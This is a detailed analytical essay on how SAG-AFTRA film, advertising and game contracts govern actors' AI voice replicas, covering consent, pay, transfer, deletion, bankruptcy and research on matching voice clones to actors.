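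The 2026 deal reverses this, but only for films that start shooting from July 2027. A studio that starts filming on 30 June 2027 can still release a replica dub in 2029 without asking the actor, and the same goes for older films under the 2023 terms. Only the actor on screen has the new right. The people who would otherwise have recorded the Japanese version have no say, and they may lose the job if the actor consents.

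### Strikes

Performers strike by withholding their work, but a replica might supply it anyway. SAG-AFTRA's position on the 2023 film contract was that using a replica would be struck work, so members would refuse any request made during a strike. However, SAG-AFTRA told members in 2024 that if they had consented before the strike, a producer could keep using the replica to the specific extent they had agreed to, and that this would not affect the union's ability to hold a strong strike. That was optimistic, because a producer that gathered detailed consents in the months before a contract expired might have finished a good deal of work without its cast.

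The union has since bargained for better terms. The interim contract that SAG-AFTRA offered game studios during the 2024–25 strike suspended consent during any strike. Under the 2026 film deal, a producer may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. A strike by game performers alone would presumably not stop a film studio from using its replicas, because film actors would still have to report for work. Uses that never needed consent, such as replica dubbing for films that started shooting before July 2027, can also continue.

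In games, GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* describes performers as able to suspend their consent to new material during a strike, while Slator describes the suspension as automatic. The May offer suggests how both could be right. Consent would have been suspended automatically for games that were on strike, and performers could have suspended it by written notice for other games. Performers would have had to repay part of their fee, in proportion to the material affected, before the suspension took effect. This would have been hardest for performers who had been paid in advance for a lot of dialogue and had already spent the money.

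Real-time generation is exempt from the suspension. Once a studio has built a replica into a game for that purpose, the performer cannot withdraw her consent because of a strike. The studios were understandably concerned that they would otherwise have to silence characters in games people had already bought. But the replica would keep producing new speech while the performer was on strike. Many online games add new missions every month, and the May offer protected replicas already "incorporated into an Interactive Program". A studio could claim that this let an existing character discuss a newly added mission. If real-time characters replace a large share of scripted dialogue, a strike will interrupt much less of a studio's business than it did in 2024.

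### Refusing a replica and losing the job

All these procedures assume that a performer can say no. But producers have always been free to turn an actor down for any lawful reason, and *FAQs on AI* confirms that they may refuse to hire someone who declines a replica. One member told the Los Angeles Times that this is "coercion" and that performers "don't really have a choice."

The union replied that the contract had not created this pressure. Producers were already making scans a condition of employment, it said, but "they just were less open about it". Advance notice replaced undisclosed scanning, which is a real improvement because an actor who knows about the request can decide whether she wants the job, call her agent, ask for narrower terms or look for other work. She can't do any of this if the permission is buried in her contract.

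A careful description of the intended use makes an actor's consent better informed, but does not make it free. Forty-eight hours is also short notice for a scan. An actor hired in May for a July shoot might first hear of the scan two days before it, after turning down other jobs to keep the dates open. Union minimum pay prevents actors from competing for a part by accepting less, but nothing prevents them from competing by agreeing to a replica. If most candidates will sign, an actor who refuses is at a disadvantage.

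The 2026 film deal requires a producer to have an "articulable business reason" when it seeks consent to a scan. That should discourage studios from scanning whole casts just in case. But the requirement is easy to meet, since "we may need to fix a scene later" would be enough, and the producer does not have to disclose its reason automatically. The performer may therefore have to decide whether to risk the job by refusing, without knowing how much the replica matters to the production.

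The games contract does more to protect performers by barring studios from collecting consent for future games at hiring. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz note that this protects performers from pressure to sign away broad rights before they have started work. When the studio later asks about a sequel, the actor has already done the first game, so refusing risks only the new deal. Players may also know her voice by then, which gives her more bargaining power than she had at her audition. An actor who voiced minor characters gains much less from the delay, because the studio can easily recast her. The rule also doesn't cover the first game, so the studio may still make consent to a replica a condition of the job. Under the franchise exception, it can include planned sequels in the same request.

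SAG-AFTRA could have sought a ban on rejecting performers for declining a replica. That would be fairer in principle but difficult to enforce, because a casting director can nearly always claim that somebody else was better for the part. A rule about when a performer consents is easier to enforce, because the union only has to compare the date of her consent with the date the studio hired her.

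## How performers are paid for replica use

An actor who consents to a replica still has to agree on a price. Studio time is the usual measure of her work, but her replica can speak a thousand lines while she is at another job. The contracts therefore base pay on the time she spends recording, the amount of speech the replica produces and the length of time the company may use it. They also defer part of the payment until the game is released.

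Each way of calculating pay distributes risk differently. An actor paid only for recording gets nothing more if the replica voices a whole series. Pay per line rises with use, but someone has to count the lines. A yearly fee is easier to administer, but it is the same whether the replica speaks a hundred lines or a million. With deferred pay, the actor must wait for a release date that the studio controls.

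### The Replica rates of 2024

The Replica Studios agreement set separate rates for creating a voice replica and using it. At 2024 rates, the performer earned at least $956.75 for a four-hour session to record the voice. A studio paid $1,913.50 to use the replica for placeholder dialogue for two years of pre-production. For dialogue in the released game, it paid $1,031.75 for the first 300 lines and $956.75 for each additional 300.

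Suppose a studio licensed a replica for a principal character with 1,200 lines. It paid $1,031.75 for the first 300 lines and three payments of $956.75 for the other 900, for a total of $3,902.00 in licence fees. It also owed the performer $475 in deferred pay. Benefit contributions of 16.5% on the combined $4,377 added about $722, bringing the total to roughly $5,099.

That total leaves out pre-production use and the fee for creating the replica, which the performer earned whether or not any studio licensed it. A performer whose replica went through every stage would have earned at least $2,870.25 more, before contributions.

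At these prices, 300 generated lines count as one session's work. An actor who recorded 75 lines an hour would need four sessions for the same part and would earn $3,827 in session fees, almost exactly what the licence cost.

### Scripted dialogue in games

Under the 2025 IMA, the performer also earns a session fee for every 300 lines of vocal replica speech, at about ten words a line, according to Slator's report on the union's summary. A single sound, such as a monster's roar or the grunt of a character lifting something, also counts as a line. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, one session fee covers about 20 minutes of speech.

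SAG-AFTRA explained in its March 2025 chart that the fee is due for each 300 lines "or portion thereof". A performer would therefore earn the same amount for a shopkeeper with six lines as for a character with 300, and two fees for a character with 301. This helps actors in small parts most, since a proportional fee for the shopkeeper would be only about $20.

The session fee rose 15.17% on ratification, with further increases of 3% in each of November 2025, 2026 and 2027, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The increases so far bring the old fee of $956.75 to about $1,169. The minimum for 1,200 generated lines is now about $4,676, and benefit contributions, at 17.5% since the end of October 2026, add about $818.

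The IMA has its own deferred payment, called Additional Compensation, which grows with the number of sessions an actor works on a game, regardless of how well the game sells. The employers' final offer of May 2025 would have counted every 300 generated lines as a session toward this payment. An actor who recorded three sessions and whose replica spoke 1,200 lines would have been credited with seven. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz report that the seventh to tenth sessions now add $285 each, up from $275.

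Performers are less certain to be paid for the creation of a voice replica under the IMA than they were under the Replica agreement. According to Slator, studios pay performers for the time they spend on work that contributes to the replica. But a studio that trains a model on dialogue it has already recorded takes none of the actor's time, so it apparently owes her nothing for making the model. Replica had to pay at least the minimum even when it used old recordings. The studio can fairly reply that it paid for the original sessions and will pay again if it uses the replica in the game. If it keeps the model but doesn't use it, though, the actor may never be paid for it.

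Pre-production use would also cost less. Under SAG-AFTRA's copy of the May offer, one scale payment would cover all placeholder dialogue for a game, with no time limit, whereas the Replica agreement required two session fees for two years. The union had already accepted the single payment, which it called "a middle ground", because some companies hire actors session by session for this work while many pay nothing for it or use no performers. An actor who would otherwise have recorded five placeholder sessions would lose four fees, while an actor whose studio used to have its own staff read the lines would gain one.

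### Unlimited speech for a fixed price

A per-line price protects a performer only if the company cannot choose a cheaper way to pay. In March 2025, the game companies proposed a single payment of at least five times scale for unlimited dialogue in a game, including speech generated during play. The table compares that payment with the per-line minimum at the old session fee, excluding bonuses and benefits.

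| Lines generated | Per-line minimum | Single payment of five times scale | Single payment, per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $956.75 | $4,783.75 | $47.84 |
| 1,500 | $4,783.75 | $4,783.75 | $3.19 |
| 12,000 | $38,270.00 | $4,783.75 | $0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | $3,189,804.50 | $4,783.75 | Half a cent |

Up to 1,500 lines, the performer does as well or better with the single payment. The studio pays nothing more for lines beyond that. In-game dialogue made up most of the speaking work in games, and the union warned members that under this proposal a studio could finish a game with a replica and never hire the actor again.

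By the end of April the companies had separated scripted dialogue from real-time generation. For unlimited scripted dialogue they offered at least six times scale for three years, renewable at the same price. If a studio let the licence lapse, it could keep the lines it had made but not generate new ones.

SAG-AFTRA rejected this version because the studio would decide when to offer it. The studio would pay by the line if it expected to need less than six sessions' worth of dialogue and offer the fixed price if it expected to need more, so the performer's real minimum would be the lower of the two amounts. The union told members that most performers worked fewer than about seven sessions on a game, but some leads worked 10, 40 or 70. Forty sessions would pay $38,270 at the old fee and $5,740.50 at the fixed price. Actors could hold out for more, but the union expected only those with exceptional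 leverage to get it.

According to the union, the companies argued for a fixed price for real-time speech and visual performances outside cinematics because these were hard to track. But the companies already tracked ordinary dialogue, and the union said they never explained why they could not pay for it by the line. Their offer of 9 May appears to drop the fixed price for scripted dialogue. It renumbers the payment clauses as though that option had been removed, although the clause on bonuses still mentions "unlimited lines".

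In March the companies also wanted the option to buy "Negotiated Use Rights", permission to use a replica for any purpose the performer agreed to, for at least ten times scale, or $9,567.50. The union compared this with a film and television arrangement that lets producers buy much narrower privileges, such as easier scheduling and unlimited overtime, from performers who earn at least $82,500 per project. It was willing to discuss the idea at a similar price and with the basic protections intact, but called the proposal as written a "non-starter".

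### Real-time generation

The contract kept a fixed price for real-time generation and could hardly have applied the scripted rate to it. At the current session fee, a line costs about $3.90, so a player who heard a hundred lines from a chatbot would cost the studio $390, far more than the price of the game. A per-line price for real-time speech would have to be a small fraction of the human rate.

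GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* reports a minimum of 7.5 times scale, which is about $8,767 at the current session fee. At the scripted rate, that sum would buy 2,250 lines, or about two and a half hours of speech. One keen player could hear that much in a weekend, and the players of a popular game could together hear that much within minutes of its release.

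The union first sought time-based terms for replica use. Its March proposal asked for five times scale for each full or partial year of use, and for consent to expire five years after release unless the performer renewed it. The companies offered a single payment of five times scale. Some online games run for a decade, and the union calculated that over that time the payment would average about $500 a year. Neither form of payment would have depended on the amount of speech generated, but annual payments would have continued for as long as the studio profited from the voice.

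On 2 May the union gave up annual payment, acknowledging that companies might find real-time generation too difficult and costly to switch off. Its counter-proposal set a minimum of 7.5 times scale, in a clause that would expire with the contract so that the parties had to negotiate a new price. The companies' final offer a week later kept the same minimum but set no expiry or period of use.

Neither GamesBeat's account of the tentative deal nor Davis+Gilbert's analysis of the final contract gives a period for the payment. Together with the union's concession, this suggests that one payment covers real-time use for the life of the game, though only the contract's wording could settle the question. For a game that runs ten years, the March formula would have produced at least 50 times scale, or about $58,450 at the current fee, compared with $8,767 for a single payment. The companies' offer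 also added the maximum Additional Compensation bonus for these performers, but that too is a fixed sum.

A performer who expects her character to talk for years should negotiate more than the minimum pay, either through a yearly fee or a further payment once the character has spoken a certain number of lines. The minimum is much better suited to a small game in which a few thousand players each ask a character two or three questions.

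### Pay for independently created replicas

The Interactive Media Agreement leaves most pay for independently created digital replicas (ICDRs) to individual bargaining. Davis+Gilbert report one exception in the final contract, where the minimum pay for real-time generation also applies to ICDRs. This improves on the companies' May offer, which set no minimum pay for ICDRs and left performers to negotiate even their health and retirement contributions.

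When a licensing platform supplies the ICDR, the performer's pay usually depends on her contract with the platform. Some platforms let performers set their own prices, as Narrativ does for advertising, but others might pay every performer the same small fee.

Film performers had a similar problem under the 2023 contract, which required producers to contribute to benefits when they used an independently created digital replica (ICDR) but did not set the performer's pay. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 agreement makes the day performer rate the minimum. Performers also get residuals, which are payments for later showings and sales, whenever an actor doing the same work in person would have earned them. If a producer licenses an actor's replica to voice a radio announcer, the actor now earns at least a day's pay and may earn more when the film is later released through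 other outlets. Game performers receive no equivalent of residuals.

A day's pay may still be low for a large voice role. It is unclear from the agents' summary whether the minimum applies to each film or to each day of work the replica replaces. Under the 2023 film contract, producers already paid for employment-based replicas by the day, based on their estimate of how many days the actor would have worked in person. Even paying by the day favours producers when the replica supplies only a voice, because an actor can record a lot of narration in one day.

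### Whether equal pay protects jobs

The argument for tying replica fees to human rates is that a studio then saves nothing on wages by using a replica. This is roughly true for scripted lines in the voice of an actor who is paid the union minimum. Under the IMA, the studio pays a session fee for 300 lines whether the replica speaks them in one afternoon or over a year.

The performer's wages are only part of the cost of a recording session. The studio also needs a booth, an engineer and often a director, and it has to find a time when everyone is free. A replica avoids most of this. It adds other costs, such as software and the time someone spends fixing badly delivered lines, but those are likely to fall as the models improve. Once they are lower than the non-wage costs of a session, using the replica is cheaper even if the performer earns the same.

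The difference is clearest when dialogue is rewritten late in production. Suppose a studio changes 30 lines of a character's dialogue on ten occasions. Bringing the actor back each time could cost ten session fees, about $11,690. If her replica speaks all 300 new lines, they fit into a single block and the minimum payment is about $1,169, a tenth as much. The studio may also be able to try many versions of a line and pay only for the one players hear, because the union describes the rule as counting lines spoken "in the game".

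Equal pay also gives less protection to actors who earn more than scale. If an actor charges three times scale for a session, the studio may offer only the minimum for her replica. She can refuse, and a well-known actor probably will, but the contract does not require the studio to pay her usual rate per line. An actor with less leverage might accept the lower rate to keep the role.

Producers can also choose kinds of replica with no fixed price. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm that advises companies in the industry, expects more game producers to turn to AI for "potential cost savings" because the new contract lets them use ICDRs at negotiable rates. This suggests that human-level pay has not removed the incentive to replace performers. The rule against more than trivial use of IMA recordings limits this option, but a studio could still build a voice from an actor's podcasts and negotiate a fee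 below scale.

Under the IMA, a studio owes no performer a per-line fee for a generic voice from a base model, so raising the price of replicas makes generic voices more attractive. This is the most serious weakness in the argument, because a rule meant to protect actors could lead a studio to replace a paid replica with a voice for which no actor is paid. It matters less when players expect a particular actor to return and more for guards, shopkeepers and other characters whose voices nobody knows yet. In film, the "significant additional value" test of 2026 partly addresses the problem. Companies that have signed no union contract can use either kind of voice without paying union rates.

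Lewis Silkin's *Whose voice is it anyway* reports that some artists criticised the Replica agreement in 2024 because they expected it to let studios replicate performances "conveniently and cheaply". The licence fee for a large scripted role matched what the actor would have earned in person, so it was not cheap. The criticism about convenience was stronger, because the contract did not charge studios for the time and trouble they saved.

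Paying human rates for replica use helps the performer whose voice the studio uses more than it helps performers as a group. She is paid for work she did not have to attend, and she may be free to take another job the same day. The actor whom the studio would otherwise have hired for a new part earns nothing. Human rates bring the cost of a replica closer to that of a session, which could persuade a studio to hire a live actor when the saving is small. They cannot do so when the studio mainly wants speed, or when the alternative is a generic voice.

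There is too little public evidence on how much studios use union replicas to test any of this. Game Developer named Squanch Games, PlaySide, Crytek and Hangar 13 as studios that had worked with Replica, but it did not report how many voices were licensed or what performers earned. Neither SAG-AFTRA nor the game companies appear to have published such figures for the 2025 IMA. The most useful figures would be how many lines replicas speak in released games and how many sessions the same actors record before and after consenting.

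## How reuse, transfer and deletion are controlled

A studio that has paid for 1,200 lines from a voice replica can generate more at almost no cost, and anyone with access to the model can copy it. Performers therefore need rules on how long a company may keep a replica and to whom it may transfer it. The Replica Studios agreement had to address this from the start because Replica made money by supplying voices to other companies.

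### From Replica to a game studio

During internal development, Replica could build and test a replica of an actor's voice, but no studio could use it. The agreement barred other uses of the actor's recordings, except for training a base model, which required separate payment.

The studio's pre-production licence lasted two years and covered only placeholder dialogue. Large games often take longer than that to make, so a studio still drafting in the third year would have needed a new licence. The actor had to consent to each licence separately, so she could have refused the new one.

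The studio needed a performance licence to release any lines, and the licence covered a single game. The 2025 IMA is looser about pre-production, where a studio can use a replica across a franchise without asking again. But Davis+Gilbert note that this exception does not let the studio use the voice as a temporary stand-in on an unrelated production.

The Replica agreement also limited sublicensing, in which a licensee lets another company use what it has licensed. Game studios often hire outside firms for sound or translation, and a publisher may move a project from one studio to another. Letting a studio pass an actor's voice on freely would have largely defeated the purpose of having her approve a named licensee and a particular project.

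Limits on the use of a voice replica are easier to enforce when the replica stays on the licensor's servers. A studio that generates speech through a website receives only audio files, so the licensor can cut off access on the day the licence expires. If the studio has its own copy of the replica, the performer has to trust the studio to stop using it.

### When a replica changes hands

A contract normally binds only the parties that signed it. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of collective agreements in *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), which held that a company that took over a unionised workforce had to bargain with the union but did not have to honour the previous employer's contract unless it had agreed to. A buyer could therefore acquire a performer's replica without taking on the duties attached to it.

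An assumption agreement closes that gap. It is a signed promise by a buyer or licensee to take over the original company's duties to performers. Under the Replica agreement, Replica stayed liable until its licensee had signed one that the union accepted. If the detective game's studio had used the voice in a second game without asking, the actor could have held Replica responsible, unless the studio had already taken over the duty. Replica therefore had a reason to choose its customers carefully and have them sign assumption agreements.

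The union's acceptance matters because a company with no money may be unable to meet the obligations it takes on. Without that check, Replica could have shifted its liability to a two-person studio that was about to run out of money.

In 2023, members asked SAG-AFTRA what would happen if a film company sold their replicas. The union's main answer, in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* about that year's film and television deal, was that the new owner would still need the performer's consent before using the replica again. It added that other laws, including the right of publicity, which lets people object to commercial use of their identity, would help against misuse by a third party, as would legislation it was still seeking. It did not say whether the seller would be liable if the new owner failed to ask.

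According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 film contract keeps the producer responsible for the replica protections even after the producer transfers ownership. The producer can end its responsibility only if the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner commits in writing to the same protections, including the performer's right to take a violation to arbitration. The union must respond within 21 days and may not unreasonably withhold approval.

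The union's approval releases the seller from liability, but the sale can go ahead without it. A producer could sell a replica to a company the union had rejected if it accepted liability for whatever that company did. Most sellers will not want open-ended liability for a voice they no longer control, so the rule should steer them towards solvent buyers. The rule gives the actor no say in who the buyer is. She can refuse to let the new owner use her voice in another film, but she apparently cannot stop it from holding the model.

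Twenty-one days suits the pace of a business deal better than the work of a union trying to check a private company's accounts. The agents' summary gives no consequence for a late answer. If silence counted as approval, the union would need staff ready to examine hundreds of replicas at short notice, since a studio selling its back catalogue could present that many at once.

The rule probably does not apply when a publisher or studio buys the whole company that owns a replica. It applies when a producer transfers "ownership of the digital replica to another party", and in a takeover the replica's legal owner stays the same. The acquired company still owes its duties to the performer, but people she has never dealt with now decide how carefully it fulfils them.

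In advertising, a producer must record any transfer of a replica on a standard form that commits the new holder to the contract's AI terms, according to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary of that year's Commercials Contract. The new holder must also tell the performer whether a union contract covers its planned project, and acknowledge that union rules forbid members to consent to non-union uses. The performer therefore learns more about the new holder's plans than she would under the film rule. However, the summary mentions no check on the new holder's finances, so she has less assurance that it could pay for a breach.

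### Keeping the model secure

The 2023 film and television contract had no clause on how producers should store replicas. SAG-AFTRA told members that many state laws governed the storage of personal information, and that in many states these laws would cover replicas as biometric data. It promised to encourage producers to do more and reminded performers that they could negotiate their own protections.

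That was a weak substitute for a contract term. State laws differ, and many biometric data laws were written with identification in mind, so they may not apply to a model that imitates a voice. A star's lawyer can add encryption terms to her contract, but an actor hired for two days is unlikely to ask for them.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), a bulletin for members, acknowledged that the union's contract for independent games also lacked storage terms "like that in the Replica Studios Agreement". In early 2024, Replica Studios, a start-up, had therefore accepted firmer written storage duties than the major film studios had.

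The later contracts do more to protect replicas. The 2025 advertising contract limits access to people with a "legitimate business need" and requires commercially reasonable efforts to protect the replica. The 2026 film deal uses almost the same words and specifies protection against unauthorised access, use or copying. The Association of Talent Agents gives a separate start date for the dubbing rule but not for these duties, so they presumably began with the contract on 1 July 2026. The association's wording does not limit them to replicas made after that date.

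The limit on access is the more useful half. If someone in marketing uses an actor's replica to record a birthday message, it takes no technical expertise to see that the company has broken the rule. "Commercially reasonable efforts" is much vaguer. It generally means what a sensible business would do in the circumstances, and neither summary lists particular measures such as encryption or a log of who opened the file. A company could take sensible precautions, have the model stolen anyway and still have kept its promise. The actor would bear most of the loss, because she cannot change her voice as she could a stolen password.

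The 2026 deal also forbids producers to use performers' fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except for on-set security. The list oddly omits voices, even though producers record voices far more often than they scan irises. The rule that audition recordings may be used only for casting protects some voice recordings. An actor has to rely on the replica terms for protection against other uses of her voice data, and those terms may not help if the producer never makes a replica.

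### What a company must delete

The Replica agreement required deletion at the end of the contract or project, with an exception for speech already embedded in a work. The exception is hard to avoid because, without it, a studio whose licence had ended would have to withdraw the detective game from sale or record the part again, and players who had bought it might lose a character. The actor has also been paid for those lines. She needs to prevent new speech, so the company has to delete the model.

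The advertising contract has the most precise deletion rule of the agreements discussed here. According to SAG-AFTRA, a producer may keep a replica until the maximum period of use ends for the last commercial made with it. To keep it longer, the producer must negotiate with the performer for extensions of no more than 24 months each. Within 90 days after its permission ends, the producer must "permanently and irrevocably delete all copies" and certify in writing that it has done so.

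The dates follow from how the contract counts the period of use. For an on-camera commercial, the period lasts 24 months, starting ten business days after shooting begins. Suppose an actor shoots a car commercial at the beginning of January 2026 and agrees that the producer may use her replica in later commercials for the same product line. The original period ends in January 2028. If the producer starts a replica commercial just before then, it has at least six months to use it, until about July 2028. The 90 days allowed for deletion then end in October.

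The producer could therefore keep her replica for about two years and nine months before needing her permission to keep it longer. It could not extend that time by making one replica commercial after another, because each has to start production within the original period. The limit is looser for performers whose deals cover other services as well as commercials, since each of their replica commercials gets a full period of its own.

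Written certification of deletion is a modest but useful requirement. A performer cannot inspect an advertising agency's servers, so without a certificate she would not know whether the agency had deleted anything. The agency still certifies its own conduct, and it could overlook a backup or a copy on a contractor's laptop. But someone has to sign a statement by a certain date, and a missing statement is easy to notice.

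The agents' summary of the 2026 film deal lists no duty to delete. The producer owns an employment-based replica and can apparently keep it for decades, as long as the producer gets any consent the contract requires. Studios can argue that they may need the voice for a sequel or a restored version, and that the actor may be glad of the fee. But the longer a studio keeps the model, the greater the risk that someone will steal it or the studio will sell it. A performer who wants an end date will have to ask for one in her own contract.

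Even a strict deletion rule may not cover zero-shot cloning. The advertising contract defines a replica as a "computer program" made in whole or in part from a performer's voice, image or performance. That definition clearly includes a fine-tuned model but may not include a stored audio sample. A producer could delete everything the definition covers, keep the finished commercial, and use it to clone the performer's voice again in seconds. The contract's consent rules might forbid that, but the deletion rule would not make it harder. Removing one person's voice from a trained base model is even more difficult.

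### The closure of Replica Studios

Replica, founded in Brisbane in 2018, shut down its service on 30 June 2025. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025) reported that the company blamed a competitive market and its failure to become profitable. Replica advised customers to download their data before the closing date and offered refunds for recent purchases. The voice library would go offline with the rest of the service. Replica was also looking for a buyer, but MultiLingual reported that it was uncertain whether the technology would continue under a new owner.

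The parties finalised the one-year union agreement in December 2023, so it would have expired around the end of 2024. Neither side appears to have announced an extension. Without one, the agreement expired about six months before the service closed, although contracts that individual performers signed under it may have lasted longer. Either way, by the summer of 2025 Replica had little basis for keeping a performer's replica, because it could no longer offer the voice to studios and the agreement required deletion once the contract or project was over.

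No one has publicly confirmed that the deletion happened. As MultiLingual reported it, the announcement gave customers instructions about their data but did not mention performers' replicas. Taking a library offline prevents customers from using the voices, but the files can stay on a disk. A company seeking a buyer also has a reason to keep them, because ready-made voices are among its more valuable assets.

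Replica may have deleted every replica, as it promised, and told the performers privately, and there is no public sign that anyone has misused one. But a duty to delete is hard to check when the company that owes it is closing, because closing companies usually lay off staff and shut their offices. Under a certification rule like the one in advertising, Replica would have had to produce written statements by 28 September 2025 if its permission to keep the replicas had ended with the service, and performers would have known by then whether to worry.

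In *Replica Studios Shut Down*, a post on a forum for the Unreal game engine, a developer who had already given a character a Replica voice asked how to add lines for a second quest. In a thread on another forum, *Replica Studios close down*, a hobbyist animator wrote that a project only a quarter finished was "dead now" without access to the voices. Both customers may well have used stock voices unconnected to the union contract. Even so, when Replica switched off its servers, its customers could keep their old lines but could not make new ones. This suggests that they had received audio and not models, which is the arrangement that best protects a performer.

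That protection is fragile. One reply in the animator's thread recommended ElevenLabs, a larger voice company, and mentioned that its $5-a-month plan included ten voices cloned from existing speech. A Replica customer could in principle upload old dialogue files there and build a new copy of the same voice, with or without the performer's permission. The exception for embedded speech leaves such files in circulation by design. Deletion is still worth doing because it removes the best and most convenient version of a voice, but it does not remove those recordings.

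### Replicas in a bankruptcy

A company that closes in an orderly way can decide to delete its files. In a bankruptcy, a court oversees the use of the company's assets to pay creditors, and a library of voice models may be put up for sale.

In its answers on the 2023 film deal, SAG-AFTRA told members that a new owner would need fresh consent, but warned that bankruptcy law was "highly complex" and might produce exceptions. In its July 2024 bulletin on independent games, the union dropped the warning and told members that "the assets cannot be separated from the obligations that attach to them".

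Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows property to be sold "free and clear" of other parties' interests under certain conditions, so that buyers will pay more for it. It seems to be an open question whether a performer's right of consent would survive such a sale. The performer could reasonably argue that it should, because her employer only had permission to use her voice on particular projects and cannot sell a permission it never had. But since the employer owns the replica, a buyer could argue that it had bought the replica without taking on the contract.

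The union has also promised to pursue grievances against anyone who uses a replica without consent. A grievance is a complaint under the collective agreement, so it works well against a company that has signed one. A buyer from outside the industry may not have signed one, and the performer would then probably have to rely on state laws that protect a person's voice. US law would not necessarily govern the sale either. If Replica had gone into liquidation in Australia, a liquidator there might have handled its assets under Australian rules.

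The 2026 film rule on transfers is weakest when the seller is bankrupt. It protects performers by keeping the seller responsible, but a bankrupt seller may have no money to pay them. The union's check on the buyer's finances helps only if the buyer wants the union's approval, and a buyer has less reason to seek it if a bankruptcy court's order already frees the buyer from the old contract.

Regular deletion protects performers better, because a company cannot sell a replica it no longer has. If an advertising agency that had followed its contract went bankrupt, it would still have only the replicas from recent campaigns and a few whose performers had agreed to an extension. A bankrupt film studio that had kept every replica could have actors' voice replicas made over twenty years to sell.

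## How breaches are found and remedied

A performer can enforce a deletion rule or a limit on transfers only if she learns that someone has broken it. She must then prove that the voice is hers and find someone with the power to make the user stop or pay. The agreements give her good ways to claim money from a company that signed them, but much less help in finding a stranger who cloned her voice from a clip.

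### Records of use

The Replica Studios agreement required the company to develop a system for tracking the use of replicas line by line. Performers' fees rose with every 300 lines, so the lines had to be counted, and Replica was well placed to count them if its customers generated speech on its servers. The log would include lines a game studio had discarded, so it would not show which ones players heard. It would still expose some discrepancies, such as a studio releasing 900 lines after generating only 600, since the other 300 must have come from somewhere else.

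A game studio that makes its own replica has no outside supplier to count how often the replica is used. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bulletin on the contract for independent games, third parties had no technology for tracking replica use automatically. The contract therefore requires the employer to describe, once the game is public, how it used the replica. The union can use this description to demand more information, and the employer must cooperate.

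The 2025 IMA adds a deadline of 90 days after a game's release for the employer to provide a usage report, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The report must detail which characters used a replica and how the employer calculated the performer's pay. An actor whose replica spoke 900 lines can then check that the studio paid three session fees. If her pay depended on a share of revenue, she would also need an audit of the company's accounts.

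The employer writes the report, which makes it less useful in the hardest cases. Suppose a studio clones an actor's goblin voice and decides that the result is not "objectively identifiable" as hers. The studio would then not consider it a replica and would have no reason to list it, so the actor would get no notice of the use she would most want to challenge. Cancelled games are a separate problem because they have no release date from which to count the 90 days.

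Someone who clones an actor's voice from a trailer without signing an agreement leaves no entry in a licensed company's log and owes the union no usage report. The actor can use these records only to rule out licensed use. If a clip in her voice contains lines that appear in no licensed project, she has some reason to suspect an unauthorised copy. But she has to come across the clip first, and that may depend on a fan sending it to her.

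### Matching a clone to an actor

Voice-matching software could in principle search for copies of an actor's voice and supply evidence that a clip imitates her. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested how well this works for professionals and found it unreliable. Kato collected about 63 hours of public speech samples, mostly from talent agencies, of 1,168 Japanese voice actors and cut them into 56,568 segments of three to four seconds.

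Speaker-identification software uses a speaker encoder, a model that turns each segment of a recording into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to recordings of the same person. To identify a segment, a program compares its list with those of all the other segments and picks the actor whose segment is most similar. It names the wrong actor when the most similar segment belongs to someone else. A standard encoder trained on mostly English speech misidentified 13.3% of segments, while one trained on about 989 Japanese voice actors misidentified 2.7%.

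Kato then combined several encoders and recalculated their scores in ways that could change which actor ranked first. In a test with 497 actors, the best combination still misidentified the speaker about 2.6% of the time. Kato calls this remaining error an identification floor. That figure is optimistic, because segments from the same demo reel share a microphone and a room, which makes them easier to match. When Kato allowed only matches between different recordings, the error rate rose to 13.0% for the combination and 13.9% for the encoder trained on voice actors.

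Changing the match threshold cannot lower this floor, because it does not affect whether *D* is greater than *S*. The errors occur because the encoders place trained voices close together and each actor performs in many styles, so an actor's narration may resemble a colleague's narration more than it resembles her own performance as a cartoon villain. A better encoder might lower the floor. Kato did not try fine-tuning the encoders, but the large difference between the English and Japanese ones suggests that suitable training data helps a great deal.

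Kato tested clones made with three public zero-shot systems. Seed-VC and Irodori-TTS each imitated 120 of the actors, and several versions of GPT-SoVITS imitated 40. Seed-VC converted six sentences read by another person into each actor's voice, using up to 12 seconds of the actor's speech as a sample. Irodori-TTS generated speech from text. Kato compared the clones with voice profiles of about 1,100 actors, and set the threshold for a match at the point where false matches and missed matches were equally common for real recordings.

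The table shows the results for the two main systems. The "outsiders" are 65 freelance actors whose profiles were not in the collection, so any match for them was false. The invented voices came from written descriptions, with no sample of anyone's speech.

| Result | English-trained encoder | Encoder trained on Japanese voice actors |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC clone missed its target | 31.8% | 18.2% |
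| Seed-VC clone pointed to the wrong actor | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Irodori-TTS clone missed its target | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| Irodori-TTS clone pointed to the wrong actor | 17.6% | 4.7% |
| Seed-VC clone of an outsider matched an actor | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| Irodori-TTS clone of an outsider matched an actor | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| Invented voice matched an actor | 16.7% | 11.7% |

With the English-trained encoder, about half the clones of outsiders were falsely matched to an innocent actor. The outsiders' real recordings produced false matches 48.9% of the time, so cloning was not the main cause. Clones were missed because an encoder gives synthetic speech slightly different numbers from real speech, even when it still picks up the speaker's identity. A threshold based on real recordings therefore does not suit synthetic speech. Crude clones were the hardest to catch. The Japanese encoder recognised 2.9%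 of clones made with version 1 of GPT-SoVITS and 64.2% of those made with version 4.

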